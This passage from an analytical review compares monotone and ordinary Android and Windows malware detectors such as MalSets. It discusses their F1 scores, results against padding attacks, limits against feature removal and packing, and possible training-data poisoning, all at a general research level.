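| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 13.1% | 64.9% |
| Maximum-based network, 10,000 strings | 42.9% | 35.0% | 18.4% |
| MalSets, all strings | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20.2% |

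MalSets' F1 of 38.4% is low. If precision and recall were equal, it would catch 365 of the 950 malicious apps among 10,000 and wrongly flag 585 benign ones. The unconstrained version would catch 457 and wrongly flag 493. MalSets still matches or beats ten of the 12 earlier detectors in the study, most of which have no protection against padding.

The open vocabulary doesn't reduce the relative loss, which was slightly smaller for the same design with 10,000 strings. It also isn't needed for the best monotone score. A maximum-based monotone network with a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 strings and no text encoder reached 40.5%, although its confidence was less useful for identifying wrong verdicts. Monotone boosted trees also improved with the larger vocabulary, but only to 28.2%.

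Five simulated attackers then added up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app. Some chose the code at random, others watched how the score changed, and the strongest knew the whole model. Each attacker's average success rate against the non-monotone detectors was between 61% and 96%. No attack caused a monotone detector to miss a malicious app.

The zeros confirm that the programs work as designed, but they add little to the proof. The experiment allowed only additions and calculated their effect from recorded feature changes, without rebuilding the apps, so a monotone detector couldn't fail.

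Retraining recovers much of the F1 that the unconstrained network loses to padding. When attackers padded all malware and the detector never learned from it, the network's F1 fell to 2.3%. When padded apps could be among the 400 labelled each month, its F1 was 36.7%, close to MalSets' 38.4%. It fell to 30.3% when attackers kept adding code until the detector both missed the app and was confident enough not to select it for labelling. If F1 falls linearly as padding becomes more common, MalSets does better once attackers pad about 85% of malware, or about 55% if they also avoid labelling in this way. A defender with reliable monthly labels may therefore prefer the unconstrained network, while one whose labels arrive late has a stronger reason to choose MalSets.

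### Malware whose features all occur in a benign app

If a benign app contains every visible feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must get one of the two wrong, because the benign app scores at least as high. Herzog and colleagues report figures of 32% of the malware with 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings. These make sense only as the share of malware whose visible features all occur in a single benign app. They describe them instead as cases in which a benign app would score at least as high if it received all of the malware's features, but that is true of all malware under any monotone detector.

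The 3% figure understates the problem, because one unusual string is enough to remove a conflict. If a malicious app has a randomly generated component name, no benign app contains all its features, but the name doesn't help to recognise the next malicious app. Using all strings instead of 100,000 cut the share from 14% to 3%, yet the F1 of the monotone networks with a text encoder barely changed, at 38.6% and 38.4%. Most of MalSets' loss must therefore have other causes.

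### Why an older test found a mild loss

Kouzemtchenko tested the same kind of non-negative network in 2018 and found a much smaller loss in performance. The dataset had 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and 545,333 features. Both the ordinary and non-negative networks missed 6.29% of the malware, but the false positive rate was 0.21% for the ordinary network and 0.75% for the non-negative one. An attack that turned on features let 96.7% of malicious apps evade the ordinary network, but none evaded the non-negative one.

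When the test data had the same proportion of malware as the whole collection, F1 fell from about 94% to 89%, a relative loss of roughly 6%. For the network of the same size in the 2026 study, the loss was 64.9%.

The number of features explains only part of this difference. When Herzog and colleagues gave their non-negative DeepDrebin 100,000 features instead of 10,000, its F1 rose only from 13.1% to 16.7%. The time between training and test apps probably matters more. Kouzemtchenko doesn't mention separating them by date, and detectors are much better at recognising malware from the same period as their training data.

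MalSets shows the same pattern within one study. In the first six months after the training year, its F1 was 76.9%, against 79.3% for the unconstrained version, a relative loss of about 3%. Over the next 30 months, the relative loss was 20.2%. Herzog and colleagues used those first six months to choose the settings for both versions, so both early scores are somewhat inflated.

One possible explanation is that an ordinary detector can clear an unfamiliar app because it contains familiar benign components, while a monotone one can't. The Windows results don't show the same trend. The gap between the two models from February 2014 was about 12 points both at first and four months later.

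### Removing and hiding evidence

Monotonicity doesn't prevent attackers from removing or disguising features. Herzog and colleagues say both are feasible but test neither. They also write that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of benign features. It doesn't guarantee this, because removing any string can lower the score if that string has the largest value in some channel.

Many strings in an Android app are names or web addresses that its developer chose. A malware author can remove these strings by replacing them with others, without changing what the app does. Incer and colleagues excluded mutex names from their Windows model for this reason, but MalSets uses every string. Some of the detection that the open vocabulary adds may therefore depend on strings that attackers can easily change. A test in which attackers rename what they control would show how much.

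Packing can hide many features at once. In the detector of Incer and colleagues, it raises the one feature that indicates a packer, but it can lower others by hiding the list of functions that the program imports. Some of their features come from running the program in a sandbox, where it has to unpack itself, so some of the evidence reappears unless the program detects the sandbox and does nothing. Defender has a similar safeguard, since it runs suspicious files in an emulator that unpacks them. MalSets analyzes apps without running them, so it misses code that an app decrypts only when it runs.

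### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also influence what a detector learns. In a 2018 Black Hat talk, *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Microsoft researchers reported that attackers had sent fake data to make malware look benign to models being trained.

Monotone detectors may be especially vulnerable to one form of training-data poisoning. An attacker could publish a harmless app that contains the strings of a malicious one in code that never runs. If the app gets a benign label, a monotone detector that learns to pass it must also pass any malware whose strings all appear in the app. An ordinary detector could learn to treat the harmless app as an exception.

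A single app like this probably wouldn't do much damage, because training tolerates some errors. But MalSets is updated each month using only the 400 apps it classifies with the least confidence, so an attacker who gets many such apps into that group could have a large effect. Incer and colleagues assume clean training data, and Herzog and colleagues leave poisoning to future work, so neither study shows how many apps an attacker would need.
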